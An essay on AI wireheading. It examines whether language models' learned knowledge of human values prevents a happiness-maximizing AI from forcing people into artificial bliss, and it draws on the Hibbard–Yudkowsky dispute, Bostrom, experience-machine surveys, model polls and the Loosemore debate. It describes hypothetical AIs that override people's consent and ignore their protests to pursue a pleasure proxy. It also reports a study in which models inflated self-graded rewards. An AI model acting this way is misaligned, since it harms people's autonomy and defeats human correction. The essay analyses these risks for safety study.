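# Does a language model's knowledge of human values rule out wireheading by AI?

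## The happiness maximizer, and why language models seem to answer it

In writing about AI safety, wireheading means that an AI puts people into lasting artificial pleasure in place of the lives they want. The name refers to a wire running into the pleasure centres of the brain. The worry is that somebody will give a powerful machine the goal of making people happy, and that it will use wires because they do this more reliably than friendship, work or good health. A hypothetical AI whose only goal is to raise some measure of human happiness as high as possible is usually called a happiness maximizer.

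Some people think large language models have made this worry out of date. These models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of which makes it clear that people do not want to spend their lives wired up to feel happy. They argue that an AI that knows this will not make the mistake of wiring people up. Their argument has more steps than it first appears to, and comparing it with the older dispute makes them easier to see.

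The word "wireheading" is used in two senses. *Wireheading*, a reference entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, warns that an AI "naively programmed to increase human happiness" could devote itself to stimulating people's brains, possibly without their consent. (The entry concedes that existing kinds of brain stimulation may only make people want more of it without making them happy, but says there is no apparent reason why a version that does produce pleasure should be impossible.) The entry also applies the word to an AI that corrupts its own measure of success, and some technical work uses it only in that sense. For example, *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes experiments on two small models whose rewards depended on grades they gave to their own work. The grades rose, but accuracy did not rise with them. Stuart Armstrong, in *Defining AI wireheading*,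 remarks that everyone is fairly clear about what it means for a human to wirehead, and that it is the AI case that needs a definition. "Reward tampering" is a better name for an AI's interference with its own reward, and it leaves "wireheading" free for what an AI might do to people.

### From smiling faces to electrodes

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made the proposal that set off the dispute. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a column in *Computer Graphics*, he argued against governing intelligent machines by laws like Isaac Asimov's, because laws are ambiguous and he did not like the idea of "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". Learning needs values that reinforce some behaviours and discourage others, as emotions do in animals, so he wanted engineers to give machines the emotion of love for all humans. Simple machines would first learn to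 recognize happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines, which would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when they were not. Predictions of future happiness, health and wealth could serve as values too. Hibbard himself saw one danger, that a machine that maximized average human happiness, as a single number, might learn behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people.

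Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the scheme would fail. In May 2003 he objected that "euphoride", an imaginary bliss drug, would satisfy the criterion, and so would quintillions of tiny manufactured mannequins (quoted in a mailing-list reply, Hibbard 2003). In a draft book chapter three years later, his example was a galaxy tiled with molecular smiley-faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the assumptions contradictory because they required a machine clever enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley-face from a human face.

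Part of Yudkowsky's answer in *Magical Categories* (2008) is about learning from examples. Suppose people label the training pictures, marking smiles as positive and frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative. A rule that counts molecular smiley-faces as smiles fits every label, and so does a rule that excludes them. People exclude the molecular face because they know what they want the category for, and the pictures do not contain that information. Yudkowsky then granted Hibbard a detector that matched Hibbard's own use of "smile" exactly, and argued that the outcome would be no better. While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Once it had advanced technology, it would tear off people's faces, wire them into permanent smiles and start making copies.

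In June 2006, Robin Lee Powell, another member of the mailing list, objected that Hibbard's machine would find the human pleasure centres and leave them switched on. In a message headed *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) replied that people in that condition do not have what most of us recognise as long-term life satisfaction. He said we recognise it in people who are active and have love and meaningful work in their lives, and that a machine as good as we are at reading human emotion would recognise it in the same people. He asked why the machine would do something to people that Powell could clearly see they would not want. Powell answered that he cared about what people say they want, whereas the machine cared only about what makes them happy.

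Hibbard's question is an early version of the present-day argument, but he later gave up the proposal he was using it to defend. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded that the machine would maximize its reinforcement by modifying humans to make them easier to satisfy. He still thought the smiley-face objection was wrong, and now considered it moot as well. I think most readers would find the problem he conceded more troubling than that objection, because it arises even if the machine detects satisfaction correctly.

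In *Superintelligence*, the book that carried these worries to a wide public, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) asked how a programmer would write down the goal of happiness. Programming languages have no basic term for it. Defining it with other human concepts only postpones the difficulty, because those concepts need definitions too, and the definitions must eventually end in mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers. A programmer facing this difficulty will be tempted to specify something cruder.

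Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where an AI achieves the goal its makers wrote, but in a way they did not foresee and would hate. John Danaher works through the examples in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). An AI with the goal of making people smile paralyses their facial muscles into beaming smiles. If the programmers forbid direct interference with the muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they change the goal to "make us happy", it implants electrodes in the pleasure centres and keeps everyone on a permanent "bliss loop". In Bostrom's own discussion, "wireheading" refers to reward tampering, where an AI seizes its reward signal and clamps it at the maximum. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 12* compare perverse instantiation to older stories about genies and King Midas, and mention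 *With Folded Hands*, from 1947, as an early application to AI.

In one of Bostrom's examples, from the excerpt *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an AI has the final goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only in roughly the intended way, by giving helpful answers, showing a delightful personality and earning money. As it becomes more capable, it makes the sponsor happier. Then it becomes intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully and reliably.

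### Three futures and a meter

Invented numbers can illustrate the mechanism. Suppose an AI can bring about one of three futures. A meter records how much pleasure each would contain, from 0 to 10. The people affected would also give each future a score if asked beforehand.

| Future | Pleasure meter | People's own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Today's life | 6 | 5 |
| A better life | 8 | 9 |
| Electrodes | 10 | 0 |

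A maximizer scores every option open to it and picks the one with the highest score. If it scores them by the meter, M, it chooses whichever future x makes M(x) largest, which is the one with electrodes. A maximizer that used people's judgement, J, would choose the better life, but J is not part of the first machine's rule. M is the first machine's objective, the quantity its choices actually increase. It is also a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people wanted.

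The objective in this example is flawed because it includes only pleasure, which is just one of the things people care about. The meter works correctly. Electrodes really do produce the most pleasure, so a more accurate meter would change nothing. Wireheading that happens because the AI's goal omits what people value besides pleasure may be called naive wireheading.

The fault also stays hidden until electrodes become feasible. The meter ranks the better life above today's life, as people do, so in a test limited to those two options the machine would work as its makers hoped, taking people from 5 to 9 on their own scale. Once electrodes are feasible, the same rule takes them to 0. Bostrom's sponsor goes through this sequence, and so do Yudkowsky's programmers while their machine is still weak.

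Banning electrodes does not fix the objective, because a drug that scores 9.5 on the meter would replace them, and if the drug were banned too, something else would replace it. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, uses an imaginary device to illustrate the problem. The device has no mind and only makes some outcomes more likely than others. Its owner wants his mother out of a burning building, so he sets it to favour outcomes in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the sky. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. He could keep adding exceptions for a long time, because each one covers only one of his many judgements about which outcomes are acceptable.

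### What training on human text adds

Language models look like an answer to Bostrom's coding problem because no programmer writes their concepts by hand. Developers train the models in two stages.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict human text. Developers collect a vast body of writing and split it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point, the model receives the text so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so the penalty is about 1.61 when p is 0.2 and about 0.51 when p is 0.6. Training repeats these steps over trillions of tokens.

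A model needs more than grammar to lower the penalty. A story might contain the sentence "When Maria found that the machine had wired her brother into endless bliss, she felt", followed by the word "sick". A model that knows only grammar has to spread its probability over hundreds of adjectives. A model that also knows how people react to such things can put more of it on "sick" and "horrified" and less on "proud", and the same knowledge helps it predict novels about drugged societies, philosophy essays and film reviews. The quarrel between Hibbard and Yudkowsky is also on the open web, where developers get much of their text. Throughout pretraining, then, a model is pushed towards value knowledge, the ability to predict or state what people would judge good or bad. But a corpus of this size includes enthusiasts for artificial bliss as well as people who find the idea revolting, and a good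 predictor has to predict both.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, relies on something like this inheritance. In January 2026 it published a constitution describing the character and values it hopes Claude will have. In it, the company expects Claude's reasoning "to draw on human concepts by default", given how much human text goes into its training.

A model fresh from pretraining only continues text. If a user types a question, it may well produce four more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training later shapes how the model answers and acts. Developers typically start by training it on examples of good answers. They then have it produce its own answers, score them using human ratings, automatic checks or another model's ratings, and adjust its internal numbers so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This scoring step changes the training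 target from predicting what a human wrote next to getting a high score.

Claude's constitution is one example of how developers try to use a model's knowledge of human values in the second stage. According to Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, Anthropic uses the document to create synthetic training data and to rank responses. The ranking depends on concepts such as honesty and care, which no one had to define in terms of memory addresses. Anthropic writes in *Claude's new constitution* that the document directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but that Claude's outputs might not always adhere to it.

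### The argument in five premises

Bostrom's programmer could not get "happiness" into code. Today anyone can type a description of the electrode future into a chat window and ask whether it would be good for the people in it. *Alignment is proven tractable*, an essay on LessWrong, goes back to Bostrom's passage in the light of this change, with the warning that a tractable problem need not be an easy one. The claim that language models have removed the danger of wireheading goes further than that essay does, and it needs all of the following:

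1. People reject wireheading. In particular they reject forced bliss, permanent pleasure imposed on people who have not agreed to it.
2. What people write shows that they reject it.
3. Models trained on that writing learn that people reject it.
4. What the models have learned about this governs what they do.
5. It goes on governing what they do under strong optimization, when a system searches very hard for whatever scores highest, and in situations unlike those of its training.

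Therefore an AI built on such a model will not wirehead people.

Under the first three premises, the model contains an accurate copy of the right-hand column for the three futures. Surveys can test whether people would really give electrodes a score near 0, and questions put to the models can test whether the copy is accurate. Under the fourth premise, that column determines the choice, rather than the meter. The older writers would have objected to this premise. Bostrom allowed that an AI might understand perfectly well what its makers meant and still pursue the goal they wrote. Yudkowsky made a related point in May 2024, when he added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* denying that the essay had ever been about what a superintelligence could not understand.

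The fifth premise requires the copy to be right about more than three familiar rows. A capable system would choose among an immense number of futures, most of which nobody has described, and it would pick the one with the highest score. A single bad future mistakenly scored 10 would be enough to make it choose badly.

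## What people and language models say about permanent bliss

Nobody seems to have asked a large sample of people to score the electrode future from 0 to 10. The closest question is one the philosopher Robert Nozick asked his readers in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which researchers have put to other people ever since.

Nozick asks whether you would plug into an experience machine for life. You float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, and it seems to you that you are writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose your experiences in advance from a large library, and every couple of years you come out briefly to choose more. While in the tank, you think it is all really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside and look after them.

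Nozick thought we would not plug into the experience machine, for three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. We want to be a certain kind of person, and he thought that somebody floating in a tank is not any kind of person. We also want contact with a reality deeper than one that people have made up. He was arguing against the view that only a person's mental states affect how well their life goes, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* calls mental statism. If that view were right, the machine would offer a better life than almost anyone has now, and turning it down would be a mistake.

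The machine is more attractive than the electrodes a happiness maximizer would use, because it supplies variety and apparent friendships and achievements, while electrodes supply only pleasure. Someone who refuses the machine because the friends in it are not real has at least as much reason to refuse electrodes, so surveys about the machine probably understate how many people would refuse electrodes. This is uncertain because some people may object mainly to being deceived, and electrodes need not deceive anybody.

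### How many people refuse

The biggest set of answers comes from professional philosophers. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey invited 7,685 of them, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. Of the 1,641 who answered whether they would enter the experience machine, 76.9% said no or leaned that way, 13.3% said yes or leaned that way, and 9.7% gave some other answer. Philosophers know what the thought experiment is supposed to prove, and some have taught it for years, so their answers are a poor guide to what everyone else thinks.

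But people who aren't professional philosophers answer similarly when the wording stays close to Nozick's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 84% refused in a 2014 study by the philosopher Dan Weijers, and 71% in a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven.

A large majority of people refuse to enter the experience machine when asked Nozick's original question, and roughly an eighth to a quarter would enter. This is decent support for the premise that people reject wireheading, but the majority gets much smaller, and sometimes disappears, when the question changes.

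### Asking people who are already inside

In 2010, Felipe De Brigard, a philosopher at Duke University, asked people about leaving an experience machine instead of entering one. He asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that they had been in the machine all along and could now leave. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 46% said they would stay. Of those told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay. Of those told that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, half still wanted to stay.

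If contact with reality mattered most to people, nearly all the students in the first and third groups should have left. De Brigard attributes their choices to status quo bias, a tendency to prefer things as they are just because they are that way. On this account, people refuse Nozick's machine because they don't want to give up the life they know, and whether that life is real matters little to them. He makes the case again in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), where he adds risk aversion as a second influence and points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning in experiences they know are simulated.

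If De Brigard divided the students evenly, each group had only about 24 people, so a result of 50% has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points either way. That margin is too wide to distinguish 46% from 50%, but the data do show that these students were far from the 71% to 84% who refuse to go in.

Basil Smith objected in 2011 that the two questions treat relationships unequally. You keep your friends if you stay out of Nozick's machine, but you lose everyone you thought you knew if you leave De Brigard's. A student who chose to stay may have wanted to keep those people, without preferring the status quo in general. Smith's own experiments suggested that this imbalance inflates the apparent bias. Weijers thought some bias would remain after correcting for it, but he has since taken up the same worry and asked whether most of the effect might be a wish to keep one's relationships.

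Why people refuse permanent bliss matters for wireheading. If they refuse mainly out of attachment to the familiar, their refusal might fade once the technology became familiar. But if they refuse because they would lose the people they love, getting used to electrodes would not prevent that loss.

Weijers tried to remove the distortions by asking about a stranger. In his version, a man called Boris discovers that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches, and that most of his best experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one for the rest of his life, and neither is the status quo for him. Weijers asked respondents what would be best for Boris himself, ignoring the effects on his family and friends and assuming that the machines never fail. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* reports that Weijers had put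 Nozick's original version to 79 people and put this one to 82, of whom 54.5% chose the machine.

Refusals fell from 84% to 45.5%, a drop of 38.5 points. With samples of this size, the true drop could be anywhere from about 25 to about 52 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The cause is less clear because the story changed in several ways. Boris has no status quo to protect, but he is also a stranger, and other experiments have found that people judge these cases differently for a stranger than for themselves. Respondents were also told to ignore his family, which removes another reason for refusing. With 82 respondents, 54.5% in favour of the machine is too close to half to show that a majority favours it, even with this wording.

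Some people may refuse the machine because it involves a tank, electrodes and a permanent change in their situation, just as they would refuse unnecessary surgery. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared it with two less invasive offers, a pill that produces the experiences and a pill that improves how a person functions. More people would take the experience pill than would plug into the machine. The pill that improves functioning is a useful contrast because it leaves people in the real world and able to do more there, so they don't have to trade reality for pleasure.

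In these experiments, people's answers to an offer of permanent bliss depend a good deal on who is choosing, what they already have and how the offer is described. The results don't show that most people secretly want permanent bliss, but a model that had learned only that people reject it would be missing most of what the experiments found.

These findings also bear on when an AI should ask people for their opinion. In the three futures compared earlier, the people affected gave their scores beforehand. The answers from De Brigard's students suggest that scores given afterwards could be quite different, since many people who believe they have always lived in a machine are content to stay there. An AI that wired people up first and asked them later might well get their approval.

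### Choosing bliss and having it imposed

In all of these surveys, the person who would live in the machine makes the choice. Even Boris, whom the respondents judge from outside, chooses for himself. So the surveys do not measure what people think of a happiness maximizer that wires people up without asking.

They still provide some support. Forced bliss would override the stated wishes of everyone who refuses the machine, and most people refuse it when the question uses Nozick's wording. Many who accept might also object to being forced. A person can want to enter the machine next year, after saying goodbye, and be horrified if an AI were to put them in tonight. Saying that the machine would be best for Boris also doesn't imply that anyone may push him into it.

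For this reason the dispute about status quo bias does less damage to the case against forced bliss than to Nozick's argument. Nozick needed people's refusal to reveal what makes a life go well, so a refusal that came from bias would be no use to him. Somebody who objects to being forced need not show that their reasons for refusing are good ones. A patient who turns down an operation out of an irrational fear of hospitals has still turned it down. (Whether a capable AI would see it that way, or would set people's refusals aside as biased, is a question about what the AI is trying to do.)

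The first premise of the argument therefore has two parts, which are supported differently. In surveys, most people refuse artificial bliss for themselves when the question uses the standard wording, but opinion is divided on some other wordings. People very plausibly reject forced bliss too, as follows from widely held views about consent, but none of these experiments tested this.

### What the models answer

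Several people have asked language models Nozick's question. In early 2025 a contributor to LessWrong gave five models the main questions of the 2020 PhilPapers Survey and published the results as *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*. The contributor asked each model how it would answer if it had opinions. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-R1 all said they would not enter the experience machine.

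Their reasons resemble Nozick's. GPT-4o's reasons include the loss of genuine experiences and personal growth. Claude's reason is that real relationships are worth more than the feelings they produce. Gemini's goes a little further than most people might: even negative real experiences are essential to a meaningful life. DeepSeek-R1's is that authenticity and engagement with the real world take priority over "hedonic simulation".

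In a more recent poll, *Should you plug into the Experience Machine?*, the AI vendor Opper put the question to six newer models: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.6 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. All six answered No. The poll is small and appears on the vendor's own website, and the page describes the models as agreeing "after discussion", so their answers may not be independent. Three of the models also mentioned Nozick, although the question didn't, so they had evidently recognised a well-known puzzle and its usual answer.

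Opper asked the models whether to plug in "to maximize your own well-being", which is close to the instruction that was supposed to lead a happiness maximizer to electrodes. All six took well-being to include real achievements and relationships, and concluded that a lifetime of simulated ones would not maximize it. Kimi K2.6 noted that plugging in would be right on a purely hedonistic theory, where only subjective experience counts. These models distinguish well-being from pleasure without help, which Bostrom's programmer had no way to make a computer do.

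The claim that models have learned the standard human answer has fairly good support, and people who think the old worry is out of date are right on this point. Models from seven developers, over more than one generation, gave that answer with reasons a philosophy teacher would accept.

### Five models and a roomful of philosophers

A unanimous No from five respondents is not necessarily stronger evidence than a 77% majority, because it would not be surprising even if quite a few people in the population would say yes. If you picked five philosophers at random from those who answered the 2020 survey, the chance that all five would refuse the machine is 0.769⁵, or about 27%.

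The same calculation gives smaller chances for other questions on which the five models of the LessWrong test agreed.

| Position | Philosophers who hold it or lean towards it | Models that gave it | Chance that five random philosophers would all give it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would not enter the experience machine | 77% | 5 of 5 | 27% |
| There are moral facts | 62% | 5 of 5 | 9% |
| Free will is compatible with determinism | 59% | 5 of 5 | 7% |
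| The mind is physical | 52% | 5 of 5 | 4% |
| Egalitarianism in politics | 44% | 5 of 5 | 2% |

The table includes only questions on which all the models agreed. They disagreed about others, such as eating meat, and only GPT-4o was willing to push a man off a footbridge to save five people. Still, five philosophers would rarely agree on so many questions. The models learned from much the same text and their developers train them in similar ways, so asking a fifth model after the first four may add very little.

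David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University's London campus, found the same pattern when he gave the PhilPapers survey questions to a range of AI models and compared their answers with the philosophers'. According to the university's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, most of the models often agreed with one another on matters that divide philosophers. Freeborn describes this as compressing "the disagreement space". It surprised him because companies present models such as Claude and Grok as having quite different outlooks. The models also differed from the philosophers in particular directions, for example by favouring vegetarianism or veganism. The university's summary gives no separate result for the experience machine.

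Freeborn is wary of calling these answers beliefs, because a model may be playing a role that the prompt suggests, its answers may be inconsistent, and they can shift under pressure in conversation. He still thinks the surveys show which positions the models express in the settings where most people use them.

Shi and Haupt's *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (2026) is a more systematic study. It examines silicon sampling, in which researchers have a language model answer a survey in place of human respondents. Shi and Haupt collected the public profiles of 277 philosophers and their answers to the PhilPapers questions. They gave each of seven models a philosopher's demographic details and specialisms, asked it to answer as that philosopher would, and turned the answers into scores between 0 and 1. Then they compared the simulated philosophers with the real ones.

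One of their measures was entropy, which describes how spread out a set of answers is. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over all the answers, where p is the share of respondents who gave each answer. The philosophers' answers about the experience machine, at 77%, 13% and 10%, have an entropy of about 1 bit. A simulation in which everybody refuses would match the majority answer but have an entropy of 0, because its answers have no spread.

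Shi and Haupt also found that models greatly overestimate how strongly philosophers' answers to different questions are correlated. To take an invented example, suppose that 15% of philosophers who think the mind is physical would enter the machine, and 11% of the others would. A philosopher's view of the mind would then be almost useless for predicting whether they would enter, but a model might predict 40% for the first group and 0% for the second. Shi and Haupt found that this happens partly because models treat specialists in a field as if they nearly all held the same views. This artificial consensus also appeared when Shi and Haupt checked their findings against the full survey of 1,785 philosophers.

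This error is fairly harmless for forced bliss, and may even help, because a prediction that everyone would refuse the machine is one more reason not to put anybody in it. The error matters more for a system that makes decisions about particular people. The 219 philosophers who would enter the machine, or lean that way, want something different from most people, and a model that predicts what a typical ethicist would say is likely to be wrong about them. It would also be unreliable in cases where ordinary people split nearly evenly, as they did over Boris.

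The two polls of models each used only one wording. In both, the model had to say whether it would enter the machine, or whether "you" should, and was not asked about a third person. Neither poll included De Brigard's version, Weijers's version or the pill. The polls also recorded only what the models said, which leaves open how well a stated refusal predicts what a system does.

### A pleasure drug for the models

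The experiment that comes closest to testing a language model with a pleasure drug is in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing*. Richard Ren and colleagues set out to measure the model's own "functional wellbeing", their term for patterns in its choices and reports that look like pleasure and pain. They offered models pairs of experiences and recorded which one each model preferred. They then used reinforcement learning to write passages that a model would prefer as strongly as possible, which they called euphorics. The euphoric for Qwen 2.5 72B describes warm sunlight, children's laughter, fresh bread, a loved one's hand and a cup of tea.

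In settings the researchers call contrived, models chose a euphoric passage over saving a human life. This result is hard to compare with the models' firm refusals of the experience machine, because a model choosing between lines of text in a hypothetical comparison isn't taking a drug or giving one to anybody. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) assesses the evidence that states like euphoria exist in language models, and notes that Ren and his colleagues remain agnostic about whether the models consciously experience anything.

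The experiment does at least show that a model's choices between described outcomes can be very strange when someone searches for the description the model will prefer most. The experience-machine polls involved no such search and used a familiar question in familiar words.

### The missing test

None of this work asks a language model whether forced bliss would be acceptable. No known published test does so, or uses the word "hedonium", a term for matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, although such tests may exist. This gap is odd, since the argument is about forced bliss and the test would not cost much.

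A good way to run the study would be with short stories that are identical except for one or two details. Each could begin with Anna, who is forty, moderately happy and in good health. A device could keep her in intense pleasure while she lies in bed and nurses look after her. The stories would differ in four ways.

- Anna has agreed after a full explanation, or nobody has asked her, or she has refused.
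- She can stop whenever she likes with a clear head, or the change is permanent.
- The text speaks of electrodes in her brain, or of a treatment for lasting happiness, or gives a dry physical description of the device.
- The decision lies with Anna, her doctor, the government or an AI responsible for her welfare.

Of the 72 combinations, 12 make no sense, because Anna cannot be the one who decides if nobody has asked her or she has refused. That leaves 60 stories. Twenty answers to each would make 1,200 answers per model, which is a small job by current standards.

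The model would have to answer two questions about each story: whether the device should be switched on, and what percentage of people would approve of switching it on. The second question directly tests knowledge of human values, and researchers could check the answer against a human sample in which each person reads only one story and so cannot guess what the study is comparing. The first question could reveal a model that predicts people's views accurately but gives a different answer of its own.

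The right answer for some of the stories should be Yes. For example, a patient agrees to an anaesthetic before an operation, or a dying woman in severe pain asks for strong sedation. Most people would presumably approve, and a model that also approves has learned something about consent and need. Without such stories, a model could get a nearly perfect score by answering No whenever a story mentions a brain and a device.

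The comparison between consent and wording would be the most informative part. Suppose two models gave the following answers. The numbers are invented and show how often each model approves of switching the device on.

| | Electrodes | Treatment for lasting happiness |
|---|---|---|
| First model, Anna agreed | 35% | 37% |
| First model, nobody asked Anna | 2% | 4% |
| Second model, Anna agreed | 3% | 45% |
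| Second model, nobody asked Anna | 1% | 40% |

Consent raises the first model's approval by 33 points on average, and the kinder wording raises it by 2. For the second model, consent adds 3.5 points and the kinder wording adds 40.5. Both models would reject putting electrodes into Anna without her consent, and an ordinary poll about electrodes would barely distinguish them. But the second model has mostly learned that electrodes sound bad, so it would approve of forced bliss fairly often if it were described nicely. An AI looking for ways to raise human happiness could easily describe its own plan that way.

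Researchers could use the same approach to test whether models have learned more than the standard reply to Nozick. They could write new versions of the stories about people already inside a machine, or people who have spent half their lives inside and half outside, and ask a model to predict how respondents would divide. The stories would need to be new because the published ones and their results are probably in the training text. A model with a good grasp of human judgement should predict a nearly even split for Boris and strong opposition to Nozick's original offer. A model that predicts strong opposition to both has learned the standard reply but not how people's answers change with the details.

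Hedonium would be a harder case. If an AI proposed converting an uninhabited planet into it, nobody would be there to refuse, so the objection that works so well for Anna would not apply. Some people would think it a wonderful use of an empty planet, and others would think it pointless or repellent. It isn't known how many would take each side, so there is not yet a human answer to compare with a model's prediction.

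## Why knowing what people value is not the same as pursuing it

If someone ran the missing test and found that a model predicted people's views about Anna almost perfectly, the result would support the third premise. It would still leave open the fourth premise, that this knowledge governs what a system does.

Richard Loosemore, a researcher at Wells College in New York State, defended something close to the fourth premise long before capable language models existed. He objected to a scenario in which a computer with the goal of maximizing human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical popularly associated with pleasure. (Bostrom's version uses electrodes instead.) Loosemore argued that a machine that mistook the drip for what people meant would also misunderstand most other subtle things, and so would be too confused to take over anything. It might not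 realise, for example, that a huge current would fry its own circuits, or know which end of a weapon to point at its enemy.

Almost everyone agrees that a dangerous machine would have to understand a great deal, including about people. They disagree about whether it would act on that understanding.

### The goal comes first

Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered Loosemore in 2013. He agreed that a superintelligent machine would know what its makers had meant, perhaps better than they did, but thought it would learn this too late. Programmers have to give the machine a goal at the start, when it is still too simple to understand them. It then improves itself, judging each improvement by the goal it already has. By the time it can work out what the programmers wanted, it uses that knowledge, like any other fact, to pursue the goal they wrote.

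Similarly, people can know what evolution selected for without pursuing it. Natural selection made sex pleasant because sex leads to children, but people who learn this still use contraception.

The programmers could try instructing the machine to adopt what they meant as its goal once it is clever enough to understand it. Bensinger answered that somebody has to write this instruction too, in a form that works before the machine becomes clever. If the programmers describe "what we meant" slightly wrongly, the machine will later adopt a slightly wrong goal, even though it will fully understand why they object. If they describe it correctly, the plan works, but they will have had to solve the problem that Loosemore expected to resolve itself.

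Bensinger also expected machines to become clever more easily than they become good. Intelligence helps with nearly any goal, so even a machine with a bad goal has a reason to become more intelligent. It is also easy to reward a machine for solving engineering problems, because we can test whether its solutions work, but we have no comparable test for its answers to ethical dilemmas.

Language models acquire much of their understanding in pretraining, before developers do most of the work of shaping how they act. Developers can therefore appeal to ideas the model already has, such as consent and well-being, which Bensinger's programmers could not do. This considerably weakens his argument about timing. The underlying distinction between knowing what people value and pursuing it still holds, because a system that already has the idea of consent may be given a goal unrelated to it.

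### The Maverick Nanny

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) went further than in his earlier essay and argued that the scenario contradicts itself. If a person seriously proposed to make humanity happy by rewiring our brains so that we were happiest sitting in bottles, most of us would doubt that person's sanity. Loosemore found it odd that people would call a machine with the same idea superintelligent.

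Loosemore blamed a picture of AI that he called Canonical Logical AI. Such a machine stores its knowledge and goals as explicit statements. A function gives each possible state of the world a number, and the machine tries to make that number as high as it can. Loosemore thought that people who imagine such machines also assume, usually without noticing, that the machine can never question its own conclusions. He called this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.

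A superintelligent machine would have many reasons to doubt itself. It would know that abstract concepts have vague edges, that its probabilities could be wrong, and that it had to stop searching when time ran out. Its programmers could tell it that the drip was plainly the result of a design error, a kind of error it knows it can make. According to Loosemore, the scenario makes sense only if the machine replies that it doesn't care. He thought a machine that knew it was fallible but behaved as if it were infallible would be too incoherent to be very intelligent.

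In a later discussion, Loosemore gave the example of a robot gardener that goes out to pick strawberries. Its planning system concludes with certainty that it should use a flamethrower. The robot knows what strawberries are for, can predict that the kitchen will receive smears of charcoal, and can hear the cooks protesting. He found it ludicrous to suppose that a superintelligent robot would go ahead.

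Loosemore's alternative was a design he called a swarm relaxation intelligence, in which very many weak constraints operate at once. A weak constraint counts for or against a conclusion without settling it. When you read a smudged letter in a handwritten note, the shape of the smudge, the neighbouring letters, the word and the sense of the sentence are all weak constraints, and you choose the reading that fits most of them. Loosemore wanted a machine's goals to be spread over the whole system and sensitive to context in the same way, so that no single badly written line could ruin everything. A plan to put people on a drip would then conflict with everything the machine knew about protest, consent and what people call a happy life. He added that nobody had built a logical AI with human-level general intelligence, whereas about seven billion swarm relaxation systems already existed in the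 form of people.

A commenter on Loosemore's essay pointed out that his comparison with people is less comforting than he made it sound, because some of those seven billion people would kill you for getting in their way. But his main idea is serious. When critics asked how he knew the machine would weigh its constraints correctly, Loosemore answered that a disastrous mistake would require most of the constraints, perhaps thousands, to fail independently and at the same moment.

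This argument depends on the errors being independent. Suppose that 101 constraints bear on a plan, each has a one-in-five chance of being wrong, and the machine goes with the majority. The majority will be wrong less than once in a billion times if the errors are independent, but one time in five if all the constraints go wrong together because the machine learned them from the same faulty source. A machine that learned all its constraints by getting high readings on a pleasure meter could have thousands of them, all biased towards the drip.

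### A mistake in the goal, or a mistake about the goal

Critics thought that Loosemore was wrong about where the machine's infallibility lay. A machine can doubt every belief it has without doubting its goal, because a goal isn't a belief and evidence cannot show it to be false. Loosemore's discussion of the paper with LessWrong readers, titled *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, includes an example in which the nanny's goal is to bring human brain chemistry as close as possible to a recorded sample. It will accept advice about pharmacology, since that helps it reach the goal. Remarks about true happiness or human rights have no bearing on brain chemistry, so they give it no reason to change what it does. Another critic said that nobody had programmed this machine to do good, so its code contained no error for it to find. A third comment, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility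 Taken Seriously?*, attributes to Yudkowsky the view that the machine would listen to people's protests, understand them fully, and carry on.

A milder version of this has happened with ordinary software. The mathematician George Dantzig once used a computer to design himself an optimal weight-loss diet, and the recipe called for 500 gallons of vinegar. A commenter with long experience of numerical optimization told this story in the LessWrong discussion, and had often seen solutions that were perfect for the problem as written but insane in reality. Dantzig's household could laugh at the recipe, but the commenter worried about computers that carry out their plans before anyone can notice such a mistake.

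Loosemore had an answer ready for people who said he was crediting machines with human values. He said his complaint was about logic, so he didn't need to assume anything about values.

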